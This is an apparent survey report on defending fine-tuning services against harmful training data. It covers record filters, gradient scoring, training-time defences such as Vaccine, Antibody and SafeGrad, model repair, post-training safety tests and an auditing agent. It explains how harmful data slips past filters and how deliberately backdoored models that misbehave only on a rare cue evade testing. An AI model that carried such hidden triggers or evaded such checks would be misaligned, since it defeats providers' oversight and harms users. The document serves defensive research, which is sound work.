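As *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, *DataShield* (2026) finds a "compliance direction" by comparing a model's activations on compliant answers and refusals. It selects the layer that matters most for safety and ranks records by how far they shift the activations along that direction. The method relies on a finding that harmless fine-tuning makes models more compliant in general. Like the refusal feature, it needs no gradients, and it doesn't require a separately trained ranking model.

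A provider can use the same technique to look for a character trait instead of compliance. Researchers call the resulting direction a persona vector. To find one for malice, for example, the provider would compare activations on malicious and ordinary answers, then score each record by how far its activations point in that direction. Most of the compute again goes to running the model over the data.

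A persona vector might work better than a refusal feature for the insecure-code problem, because the leading explanation for that problem is a shift in character rather than a loss of refusals. However, a provider would have to choose the traits in advance and could miss one it hadn't thought of.

### Scoring records by their gradients

A gradient gives a more direct estimate of a record's effect on the model. The reasoning is the same as for gradient conflict, applied to one record at a time. If the gradient of a record's loss points in broadly the same direction as the gradient of a safety score, a small training step on that record makes the model less safe. A provider can calculate the dot product of the two gradients for every record and remove the records with the highest values.

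*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used an early version of this idea, comparing each record's gradient with gradients from harmful answers and from refusals to the same requests. According to Reddy and colleagues, training on the 100 harmless records that scored worst raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) to over 70%, compared with 13% for a random 100. Many of the worst records were lists or maths questions, which contain nothing for a content filter to flag.

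*GradShield* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) turns gradient scoring into a full procedure for a provider. The provider first fine-tunes the model on the whole file and tests its safety. If the model passes, the provider releases it without scoring any records. If it fails, the provider goes back to the original model and scores each record.

They need a measure of safety that has a gradient, so they use how strongly the model prefers "I" (as in "I can't") to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. A single harmful request was enough in their tests. They then fit one or two bell curves to the records' scores to choose a threshold, remove the records above it, and train and test again. If the model is still unsafe or does too poorly on the customer's task, they adjust the threshold and repeat the process. If no threshold works within a set number of attempts, they reject the job.

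Most of the experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary records, which were dialogue summaries, mixed with 100 damaging ones. The table gives the attack success rate for three kinds of damaging data. The "identity-shift" records come from earlier work by Qi and colleagues and contain no openly harmful requests.

| Filter | Harmful questions with harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Identity-shift records |
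|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard did well on explicit harm and poorly on the identity-shift records, as one would expect from a content filter. OpenAI's tool did surprisingly badly on explicit harm, and its result also depended on which ordinary data the harmful records were mixed with. For the same kind of harmful records, the attack success rate after filtering was 52% when they were mixed with maths problems and 98% when they were mixed with easy science questions.

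Hu and colleagues report that scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, which adds 25% to a four-epoch job. That figure excludes the second training run, so a four-epoch job that fails, goes through scoring and passes on the next attempt takes nearly nine epochs' worth of computing. Files with many harmful records may need more attempts. When half the records were harmful, the rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% were harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

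For an honest customer whose model passes at once, the procedure adds almost nothing beyond the safety test. But it works only if that test measures safety accurately, which Hu and colleagues assume. The gradient score measures only a tendency to comply. A model that still began its refusals with "I" but gave malicious answers to innocent questions could pass both the safety test and the gradient check.

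Reddy and colleagues made gradient scoring fast enough for large datasets. They compress each record's gradient and calculate it for only the last four blocks of the model, so the program doesn't have to work backwards through the whole network. They processed 939,343 records in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. At that rate, 10,000 records would take one H100 about five minutes, though a larger model would take longer.

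One study removed the 20% of records whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers, then trained several models on the rest. This cut the success of one automated attack by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, and largely preserved the models' abilities. The filtering also did better than asking a language model to judge the records.

Removing a fixed share of records is a problem for a fine-tuning service because the filter would remove 20 of the retailer's 100 emails whether or not anything was wrong with them. Reddy and colleagues found that the records it removed from the large dataset included many about failed tool calls, arithmetic word problems and straightforward coding tasks. A business could reasonably want a model to learn any of these.

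The same team tested whether gradients can link a tuned model's malicious answers to the insecure code in its training data. They measured how closely each training record's gradient resembled the gradients of malicious answers collected from two tuned models. For a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure record scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both tests used answers from models already trained on the insecure code, so the method may help investigators trace the damage afterwards, but the tests don't show that a provider could have predicted it.

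Each team reports that its own method did best. Hu and colleagues found that SEAL, a competing method for selecting data, left the attack success rate at 98%, and Reddy and colleagues report that their method beat the one from He and colleagues. A comparison by people who built none of the methods would be more convincing.

### Trying the data out

The provider can also train a copy of the model on the data and examine the result. GradShield begins with a complete run of this kind. The cost to a provider is hard to know, but the prices customers pay give a rough idea. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports paying OpenAI $17.42 to train GPT-4o mini on Alpaca for five epochs and $37.95 to train it on Dolly.

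A short trial would cost much less. The provider could train on a tenth of the records for one epoch, run a safety test and discard the model. This would take 2% of the training needed for a five-epoch job on the full file. At the price of the Dolly job, that is about 76 cents, plus the cost of the test.

The short trial should catch the worst cases, since five updates were enough to undo much of Llama's safety when all the data was harmful. It could miss damage that builds up slowly. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early often kept a model from becoming generally untruthful, so a short trial may look better than the finished job. A sample can also miss harmful records. If a file contains ten, a random tenth of the file will include none of them about 35% of the time.

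### Whether records can be judged one at a time

Except for the trial run, these methods score records, but harm is a property of the trained model. This is a serious objection to relying on an upload check, however accurate the classifier is.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out that harmless-looking records can do damage, and that tools for detecting toxic text may miss them entirely. Gradient methods partly address this problem because they measure a record's effect instead of its content.

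Checking records individually can't fully establish whether an upload is safe, because a record's effect depends on the rest of the file. In OpenAI researchers' experiments with mixed data, bad records caused misalignment only once they made up a large enough share of the file. A wrong answer that is tolerable in one file could therefore contribute to misalignment in another. Its effect also depends on the learning rate and the model, neither of which is in the file.

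In GradShield, Hu and colleagues would ideally measure a record's harm by training once with it and once without it, then comparing the two models' safety. That would take too many training runs, so they approximate the difference with gradients. They prove that the main term in their approximation is proportional to the learning rate η, and that the error is at most of order nη², where n is the number of training steps. Relative to the main term, the error bound therefore grows in proportion to nη, so ten times as many steps at the same learning rate makes it ten times as large. The score they use in practice is rougher still, because they calculate it only at the model's starting point, before any other record has changed the weights.

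Researchers have also shown that customers who set out to do so can get harmful data past filters.

An upload check can still give useful evidence. If it flags 70 violent records and a person confirms them, the provider knows that the file contains violent text, though not whether the customer has a good reason for it. If it flags nothing, the provider knows only that the check found no records of the kinds it can recognise. That result reduces the risk from careless customers, who haven't tried to hide anything, but it is much weaker evidence about the model that training will produce.

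A provider can check the uploaded file as a whole instead of judging each record separately. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) compares the customer's data with the data used for safety training. In tests on Gemma 2 models, fine-tuning weakened safety less when the two datasets were less similar. A provider could measure this similarity before training and, where it is high, test the model more thoroughly afterwards.

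Rejecting a file on this basis would be harder to justify, since the customer has done nothing wrong by uploading data that happens to resemble the developer's safety data. A service that hosts another company's model may not be able to make the comparison, because it may not have that safety data.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that receives the dataset, the original model and the tuned model. The agent reads the data, works out what the customer might be trying to teach, and questions the tuned model accordingly. The agent caught 50% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If 10 jobs in 1,000 were harmful, it would catch five and wrongly flag about ten, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

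The agent answers the objection better than a record filter can because it judges the dataset and the model together, but it runs only after the provider has trained the model. GradShield also relies on a finished model to decide whether a file needs filtering. Of the file-level methods here, only the similarity comparison works entirely before training, and it estimates how vulnerable a model's safety is but does not show that a particular job will damage it.

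## Protecting the model before and during training

Some damaging records will pass even a careful upload check, so a provider can also try to limit their effect on the model. It can prepare the model during safety training, before any customer's data arrives, or change how the customer's fine-tuning job runs.

Researchers usually test these defences on a mixed dataset,

D = (1 − p) · benign + p · harmful,

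where p is the harmful ratio and each term gives a share of the file. The provider doesn't know p in advance. A useful defence therefore has to work at many values of p, including zero, since most customers have presumably uploaded nothing harmful.

### What the provider must see and control

A defence applied during safety training doesn't require the provider to see the customer's data. Whoever does the safety training, usually the model's developer, needs only safety datasets like those in the standard threat model. Every customer's fine-tuning job then starts from the same strengthened model and runs as usual.

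A defence that runs during the customer's fine-tuning job needs a program to read each batch of records, and the provider must control how that batch changes the weights. This lets the defence respond to the data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that protection fixed earlier, during safety training, may not cope with a job that has unusually many steps or large updates. Neither kind of defence requires staff to read the customer's file.

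### Safety training that simulates later damage

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combine two earlier methods, Vaccine and Booster. Both train the model to refuse while simulating the damage harmful fine-tuning would do.

Vaccine works on the model's activations. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the outputs of a model's attention layers, and that the shift grows as p rises. Vaccine shifts these outputs on purpose during safety training. For an output h, the program computes the gradient g of the loss on refusals, which is the direction that makes refusals less likely fastest. It scales g to a fixed length ρ and adds it:

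h̃ = h + ρ · g / ‖g‖.

If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with ρ = 2 the program adds (1.2, 1.6). It then updates the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift.

Booster works on the weights. The program computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful answers and takes a small trial step that makes those answers more likely. It computes the gradient again at the new position, g̃_h, and puts the weights back. In the combined method, the actual update then uses

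g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h),

where g_s is the gradient for refusing under Vaccine's shift and λ sets the strength of the extra term. That term pushes the model towards weights from which a step of harmful training would achieve little.

Akram and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B this safety training with 5,000 refusals, then fine-tuned it only on 500 harmful records (p = 1). The model refused all ten test requests before the harmful training but only two afterwards, while a model trained with Vaccine alone refused three and one trained with Booster alone refused five. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the combined method's answers the safest of the three, at 0.315 against 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster, where lower is safer. Akram and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals.

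Ten requests are too few to show such a trade-off. When the team repeated the combined method with identical settings, the model refused four requests instead of two, and they acknowledge that the difference between two and five is not statistically significant. They also didn't test a model with ordinary safety training, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three methods helped, and they didn't measure performance on ordinary tasks. Each step of safety training requires more computation, about four passes through the model instead of one, but the provider does this training only once, and customers' jobs take no longer than before.

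Nguyen and colleagues compared Vaccine and Booster, separately, with an undefended model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks, with 20% of the records harmful. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 33.6% of test requests with no defence, 19.0% with Booster and 40.9% with Vaccine. Vaccine did worse than no defence, although the team was testing other people's methods against its own.

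A harsher approach is to make the model stop working if someone trains it on harmful data. Huang and colleagues describe several such "collapse traps". During safety training, the program simulates a step of training on harmful data and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with gibberish. This might deter a malicious customer, who would get nothing useful. But a careless retailer that left a few dozen bad emails in its training file might also get a broken model, without knowing why.

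### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

The simplest defence during fine-tuning is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's file, so the model keeps training on refusals while it learns the customer's task. The provider needs only a set of these examples and the ability to change the training data.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, using 100 safety examples and customer files of 1,000 records. The ordinary records were film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Mixing in the safety examples cut the share of harmful answers from 34.9% to 3.1% at p = 0.05, but only from 53.8% to 37.5% at p = 0.25. Accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94% throughout.

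The protection may have weakened because the harmful records came to outnumber the 100 safety examples. There were 50 harmful records at p = 0.05 and 250 at p = 0.25. A provider could add more safety examples, but it doesn't know how many it needs. Huang and colleagues note that the number also has to grow with the size of the customer's file, and the extra computing grows with it. The 100 examples added 10% to a file of 1,000 records, and the same proportion would add 1,000 examples to a file of 10,000.

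Researchers have tried to make the same safety examples more effective. A method called Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and training on the safety data, with a penalty for moving the weights too far in either phase. In Yi and colleagues' tests, it did worse than plain mixing, and 44.5% of the model's answers were harmful at p = 0.25. Another method rewrites the safety examples to match the format and style of the customer's records. For the retailer, the harmful requests in those examples would be written like shoppers' emails.

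### Reducing the pull of harmful records

Nguyen and colleagues' Antibody defence leaves every record in the file but makes the model learn less from those that look harmful. It relies on the model's own safety training to identify them. A model that refuses harmful requests should assign a higher probability to a standard refusal than to the answer in a harmful record, and the reverse should hold for an ordinary record.

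For each record, the program computes a score,

r = log [ p(answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt) ],

using one of 100 generic refusals. It then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ).

The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights differ, and Nguyen and colleagues used τ = 1. Suppose a batch has three ordinary records with a score of 2 and one harmful record with a score of −1. Ordinary training would count each record as 25% of the update. With τ = 1, each ordinary record counts for about 33% and the harmful one for 1.6%. The program recalculates the weights for every batch as the model changes.

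This only works while the model is still more likely to refuse than comply, so Antibody also changes the safety training. It moves the model toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss on harmful answers, so harmful records produce small gradients when the customer's job begins. The calculation is close to Booster's, but Antibody adjusts the strength of the extra term at each step. The safety training also simulates a harmful step and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

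After ordinary training on 1,000 records, mostly maths problems, Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers rose from 2.1% at p = 0 to 27.9% at p = 0.25. With Antibody, it stayed between 0.9% and 1.3%. At p = 0.2, Antibody cut the share from 14.5% to 0.6% on Qwen-2-7B and from 32.1% to 0.9% on Gemma-2-9B. All three models also did slightly or moderately better at maths with Antibody than without it.

Antibody performed worse in some of the other tests. When the customer's task was AlpacaEval's general instructions, 24.2% of answers were still harmful, compared with 39.5% without the defence. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Gemma-2-9B, after training on film reviews, gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time. AlpacaEval is the closest of these tasks to the retailer's because it requires free-form replies, but its result comes from a single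 run.

The formula for the weights has two further limits. Because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, a batch of equally suspicious records gets the same update as in ordinary training. If a customer uploaded ten harmful examples and nothing else, the changed safety training would therefore be the only obstacle. The score also depends on the model's tendency to refuse a request. The model would not tend to refuse an ordinary programming request, so a record that answers one with insecure code would probably keep most of its weight.

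### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Yi and colleagues' own defence, SafeGrad, works on the combined gradient of a batch instead of on single records. At each step, the program computes the gradient g of the loss on the customer's records and the gradient s of the loss on a batch of safety examples. If g · s is negative, the gradients conflict, and the program removes the part of g that points against s:

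g′ = g − [(g · s) / ‖s‖²] s.

If g · s is zero or positive, it leaves g alone. The name for this procedure is gradient surgery.

For example, a model with two weights might have a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). Their dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. The formula gives (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a small step of size η using the original task gradient would raise the safety loss by about η. With (3, 0), the safety loss stays about the same, and the task loss falls by about 9η instead of 10η.

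SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient itself, which makes the full update (3, 1) in this example. Each step now lowers the safety loss by about η and the task loss by about 8η. The customer's model still learns its task, but the task loss falls by a fifth less per step than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The two gradients conflict much less in practice than in this example, where their cosine similarity is −0.32. Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 for a file with no harmful records, −0.05 at p = 0.25 and −0.16 for an entirely harmful file. The projection removes a share of the gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, so even at −0.16 it would remove less than 3%. This helps explain why the defence hardly affects accuracy.

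The figure for a clean file also suggests that gradient surgery has little to remove when ordinary data weakens a model's refusals. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that gradient conflict is not the main cause of that damage. Any protection for an honest customer would therefore have to come mostly from the added safety gradient.

The method for calculating the safety gradient has a large effect on how many answers are harmful. SafeGrad keeps an untouched copy of the original model and penalises the tuned model for assigning different probabilities to the possible next tokens when it answers a harmful request. This provides more information than training on refusals, in which the model learns only which words to prefer. With ten safety examples, this version left 4.6% of answers harmful, compared with 31.5% for the version trained on refusals.

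On Gemma-3-4B and film reviews, SafeGrad kept the share of harmful answers between 3.3% and 4.4% for every p from 0.05 to 0.25. Averaged over the same values of p, it cut that share from 53.1% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy within half a point of ordinary training. Running the second model raised GPU use, measured as memory multiplied by time, to 3.8 times that of ordinary training. A version without the second model used about twice as much as ordinary training, but it left 11.7% of answers harmful at p = 0.2, compared with 4.4% for the full version.

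### Why the results are hard to compare

The table gives averages over the values of p that each team tested, except for the combined Vaccine and Booster method, which has results for only one value.

| Defence | Model and task | p | Harmful answers, without → with defence | Task accuracy, without → with defence | Compute compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and Booster combined (Akram and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, no ordinary task | 1 | No undefended model; refused 2 of 10 requests, 4 of 10 in a repeat | Not measured | About 4 times per step of safety training |
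| Mixing in safety examples (Yi and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B, film reviews | 0.05 to 0.25 | 49.4% → 22.8% | 94.3% → 94.2% | About 1.1 times, judging by the number of records |
| Antibody (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, maths | 0 to 0.25 | 16.5% → 1.1% | 11.3% → 15.1% | 5.8 times for safety training, 1.8 times for the customer's run |
| SafeGrad (Yi and colleagues) | Gemma-3-4B, film reviews | 0.05 to 0.25 | 49.4% → 4.0% | 94.3% → 93.7% | 3.8 times, in memory multiplied by time |

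The three-point difference between Antibody and SafeGrad in the table doesn't show that Antibody is safer, because the two teams tested under different conditions. Both teams also tested another defence, Lisa, on film reviews at p = 0.2, and their results differed by about 20 points. Nguyen and colleagues found 22.9% harmful answers with a Llama-2-7B model they had safety-trained themselves, while Yi and colleagues found 43.3% with a finished chat model from Google. The teams also used different test requests, different classifiers to judge the answers, and very different amounts of safety data.

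Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that researchers had tested over 60% of them on a combination of datasets nobody else had used. Their toolkit, SafeTuneBed, runs different defences on the same data with the same measures. They used it to compare ordinary LoRA training, Vaccine and Lisa on Llama-2-7B-chat across seven customer tasks, with harmful examples making up 0%, 5% or 30% of the training data. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, so odd but harmless answers can also count as successes.

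When 30% of the training data was harmful, Lisa did best. With Alpaca as the customer's data, 18.6% of harmful requests succeeded against the Lisa model, compared with 38.5% against each of the models trained with ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. Vaccine had slowed the decline in safety at 5%, but at 30% it was hardly better than no defence. On clean data, up to 39% of harmful requests succeeded against the models trained with Lisa, compared with between 12% and 25%, depending on the task, against those trained with ordinary LoRA or Vaccine. Lisa was therefore the riskiest of the three for some honest customers, and a provider that compared defences only at high values of p would miss this.

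General knowledge hardly changed under any of the methods. Hossain and colleagues did not include Antibody, SafeGrad or the combined Vaccine and Booster method in this comparison, so the best figures in the table come only from the teams that built those methods.

### What these defences cost the customer

All of these defences let the provider protect the model without deciding whether a customer is careless or malicious. The retailer may lose the whole job if an upload check wrongly flags a file, whereas the model only learns less from a record that Antibody wrongly flags. This is an advantage for the small customers who complained about rejected files.

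But the customer also doesn't find out that anything happened. Ayala's organisation, which needed violent text to train a classifier, received an error message. If the provider had instead given less weight to suspicious records, the job might have finished normally and produced a classifier that was bad at recognising violence. The provider could avoid some confusion by reporting how much weight each record received. A customer who wanted proof that the job ran as ordered would need the provider to disclose the defence, because the proof would have to cover it.

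The tests partly support the worry that defences slow legitimate learning. Antibody improved maths accuracy overall, but when Nguyen and colleagues tested its parts separately, the changed safety training raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0%, and adding the weights during the customer's run lowered it to 13.8%. That addition also cut harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%, which many providers would consider a good trade. For SafeGrad, putting much more emphasis on safety lowered accuracy by about a point and improved safety only a little further.

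These losses are modest, but most of the tasks were easy to learn or score. Classifying a film review, for example, takes only one word. A retailer wants its model to learn a tone and a set of policies. A defence that favours answers to which the model already assigns a high probability might slow that learning, because a harmless reply in an unusual house style would start with a low probability and therefore a low weight.

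All four teams worked with open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Tinker offers models with up to 1 trillion, and OpenAI hasn't published comparable tests on its own models. The defences may work just as well on much larger models, but the evidence from small ones isn't enough to tell, especially since susceptibility to harmful fine-tuning varies so much between models. The teams measured how models answered harmful requests, but none checked whether they gave malicious answers to innocent questions, which is the problem that training on insecure code causes.

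Control of the training loop is the hardest requirement to meet on some services. OpenAI could add gradient surgery to its jobs without changing what customers upload, but on Tinker this would conflict with the terms of the service. Thinking Machines could still offer Tinker customers a model with strengthened safety training, but those customers choose their own learning rates. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Antibody's protection began to fail at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times their usual setting, even with the weights in place during the run. They had used a rate five times higher than that for the safety training itself, so 0.0001 isn't an extreme value. Huang and colleagues also report that early defences generally held up only under certain training settings.

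### Repairing a model after training

A provider can also let the job run normally and repair the model afterwards. The simplest idea is to move the weights part of the way back towards the safe model:

θ_repaired = (1 − α) θ_tuned + α θ_safe.

Setting α = 0 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, and α = 1 restores the model the customer started with. For a LoRA adapter, the repaired weights are W + (1 − α)BA, so the repair shrinks everything the adapter has learned, including the retailer's tone and policies.

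Researchers have therefore looked for ways to undo only the harmful part of the change, and Huang and colleagues describe several. SafeMerge moves the weights back only in the layers that matter most for safety. Safe LoRA uses the difference between a model before and after safety training, for instance Llama-2-7B and its chat version, to work out which directions of change are safe. It then projects the customer's update onto those directions. Antidote identifies individual weights that contribute to harmful answers and sets them to zero.

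A host could repair a saved checkpoint even on a service like Tinker, because repair doesn't require control of the training loop. But the host may not have everything it needs. Safe LoRA, for example, requires a version of the model from before safety training, and many developers don't release one. Customers who can download their weights may also have copied them before the repair.

The provider also has to decide which models to repair. If it repairs all of them, honest customers lose some of the task performance they paid for, even when their models were safe. If it repairs only the damaged ones, it first has to find them, then check that each repaired model refuses harmful requests and still does the customer's task.

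## Testing the tuned model before release

After training, the provider can prompt the tuned model and score its answers instead of predicting its behavior from the training file. But these tests cover only the provider's own prompts, and customers will send different ones.

### From questions to a verdict

The provider chooses categories of harm and collects prompts for each, such as requests that a safe model should refuse. It sends the prompts to the tuned model and scores every answer, usually with a classifier or a second language model because there are too many answers for people to read. It calculates the share of answers that failed in each category. If any share exceeds the limit for its category, the provider blocks the model. Otherwise, the customer can use it.

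Of OpenAI's 13 categories, three cover hate, harassment and threats, two cover self-harm and two cover sexual content. The other six are violence, illicit acts, propaganda, advice and two levels of sensitive data. An outsider can learn little from some of the definitions. For instance, OpenAI defines "advice" as advice or guidance that violates its policies. None of the definitions refers to deception or insecure code. OpenAI's guide also omits the pass thresholds and the number of prompts.

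A customer whose model fails can look up the result for each category. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to change in the training data. It also points customers to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. A retailer whose model failed on illicit acts could add examples of refusals to its training file and train again.

Microsoft tests the tuned model for the same four categories of harmful content as in its upload check, none of which covers fraud or malware. It simulates a conversation with the model, as it does when testing its base models. A conversation could expose a model that refuses at first but gives in when the user asks again. Microsoft blocks the model if it produces harmful content too often, but doesn't publish the acceptable rate or let customers change it.

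The result can also depend on the standing instruction that the provider puts before each prompt. Microsoft tells customers to use a tuned model with the same instruction they trained it with, because otherwise it may not perform as expected. A safety test should use that instruction too. If the retailer trained its model to act as a support agent for a particular shop, testing it without that instruction would examine it under conditions its shoppers never encounter. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft explains in its guide whether its test uses the customer's instruction.

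A fixed limit on the failure rate also doesn't account for how the base model behaved. Suppose the limit is 10%, and training raises a model's failure rate from 2% to 8%. The model passes, although it now fails four times as often. Another model might go from 9% to 11% and fail the test, mainly because of faults it had before the customer trained it. Running the same prompts on the base model would let the provider tell these cases apart. That would be especially useful to a host that didn't do the original safety training.

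### How chance affects the verdict

Suppose a provider sends 30 prompts in each of 13 categories and blocks any model that fails more than three prompts in any category, a limit of 10%. A model with a true failure rate of 5% in every category has a 93.9% chance of passing any one category. Its chance of passing all 13 is 0.939¹³, or about 44%. The provider would block this model more than half the time, although its true failure rate is half the limit.

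A model that fails 20% of prompts in one category, and none in the others, would wrongly pass about 12% of the time. With 300 prompts per category and the same 10% limit, wrong passes and wrong failures would both become very rare, but the provider would have to generate and score 3,900 answers for every model.

A model can also fail because the provider changed or broke the test. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. After the model failed OpenAI's test, the customer retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same seed and settings, and the new model also failed. A reply in the thread stated that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault was probably OpenAI's. One report is not enough to estimate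 how often OpenAI blocks acceptable models.

### Who pays for a blocked job

If Microsoft blocks a tuned model, it doesn't charge for the training run, according to a November 2025 version of its guide.

In early June 2026, AWS warned Bedrock customers that they "may also be billed for the failed fine-tuning jobs" if its automated tests found that the tuned model's answers broke the model developer's licence terms or policies. By October, AWS had rewritten its documentation page and removed the warning, at least on its European site. Customers can't tell from the new version whether AWS would still bill them for blocked jobs.

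The June warning was also the clearest sign that Amazon tests the answers of tuned models. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, in a version from August 2026, lists an error message for jobs that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. The message refers to "materials" in the job, and AWS advises customers to check their training data, so the error could equally come from a check of the uploaded data or a test of the finished model. Neither that page nor OpenAI's guide mentions the cost of a blocked job.

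Microsoft's policy seems fairer to an honest retailer whose emails happened to weaken the model's refusals, since the retailer gets nothing it can use. A provider that bears the cost also has a reason to avoid blocking good models. Free training lets a malicious customer keep trying, but charging would hardly stop someone who expected to profit from fraud, since the jobs in the auditing study described below cost $120 on average.

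### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tuned model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts. If its true failure rate is q, and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰.

If a tuned model fails each test prompt independently with probability q, the chance that it passes all 300 prompts is (1 − q)^300. This chance is 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A model that failed more often would be unlikely to pass every prompt, so a provider that sees no failures can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. For other numbers of prompts, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same bound as the full formula.

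A failure rate just below 1% could still mean many harmful answers on a busy service. If the model fails on one in 1,000 prompts, a test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of finding no failures. The provider would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, it would probably see only a few, and the model would still pass if the threshold allowed that many.

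The bound is weaker for a single category. Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, which other researchers have adopted as a standard test, include only 30 per category. If a model fails none of the 30 malware prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate in that category is about 9.5%. Rewording each request ten times would produce 300 prompts but much less information than 300 different requests, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others.

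Scoring errors also matter. If the classifier detects only 80% of harmful answers and flags none across 300 prompts, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 1.2%. The classifier may also be worst at detecting the harm in question. For example, subtly wrong medical advice is harder to detect than a threat.

These figures apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. A provider could send 10,000 harmful requests to one of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models and learn almost nothing about its malicious answers to ordinary questions. To find those, the provider would have to test ordinary questions too and score the answers for malice.

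### Behaviour that depends on a rare cue

Some tuned models behave badly only when a prompt contains a particular cue, such as a phrase or a certain format. The failure rate in a test is then roughly

q = c × h,

where c is the share of test prompts that contain the cue and h is the failure rate when it is present. Even if the model fails every time it meets the cue, q is zero when none of the prompts contains it.

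Larger random samples barely help. Suppose the cue is one six-digit order number out of a million. A test with 300 different random order numbers has a 0.03% chance of including it, and a test with 3,000 has a 0.3% chance. Every prompt had the same small chance of revealing the earlier fault, which the test missed 74% of the time, but almost no prompts can reveal this one.

A customer can deliberately train a model to behave harmfully in response to a particular prompt. When Microsoft announced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it listed stopping "bad actors" from adapting powerful models among its reasons for extra checks. That aim is harder to meet because these customers are the most likely to know which prompt triggers the harm and the least likely to tell the provider.

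Misbehaviour that depends on a cue can also arise by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that after training on good data had apparently removed misbehaviour, a cue could bring it back. The retailer's standing instruction could be such a cue if it appeared in every training record. This cue at least is easy to test for, because the provider can copy the instruction from the records. More generally, the training data is the best place to look for a cue, since the model must have learned to respond to it there.

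### An auditor that reads the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* puts this idea into practice. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, that examines the data and both models with several tools, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. John Schulman, one of the study's three researchers, works at Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker.

With the simplest tools, the agent reads the training file one record at a time and sends the same question to both models to compare their answers. It can also get a summary of the whole file. To produce it, another model reads the records in groups of 100 and picks out any that look suspicious, and a further pass condenses the results.

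The agent can run the standard test of 330 harmful instructions, or a version adapted to the data. For example, if every training record starts with the same unusual instruction, the agent can put that instruction before all 330 requests. It can also write and run short Python programs. At the end, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, along with its evidence. Scores of 0 to 2 mean minimal risk, and scores of 9 or 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures.

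The researchers tested the agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from harmful fine-tuning jobs that reproduced examples from earlier research. These included a model trained on insecure code, a model trained on a file in which 1% of the records were harmful, and several that misbehaved mainly in response to certain kinds of prompt. According to the researchers, these models got past existing defences. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no records in most of the harmful files. In the file with 1% harmful records, it flagged only harmless ones, including a passage reflecting on death.

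The other five models came from harmless jobs, which the researchers chose to be difficult. The training data consisted of the general collections Alpaca and HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and the insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The researchers then chose a score above which an audit counted as an alarm. When the agent had all the tools and the threshold was 9, 90 of the 160 audits of harmful jobs (56.2%) raised an alarm, as did 1% of the audits of harmless jobs. The researchers round the detection rate down to 50% in their conclusion.

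The agent audited each harmful job 20 times and flagged every job at least once. It could often explain the problem too, by naming the instruction or phrase that made the tuned model comply with harmful requests. It had the most trouble with a model trained on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, because nothing in the lists looked harmful.

### What each tool added

The table shows the share of harmful audits the agent caught at three false-alarm rates.

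| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
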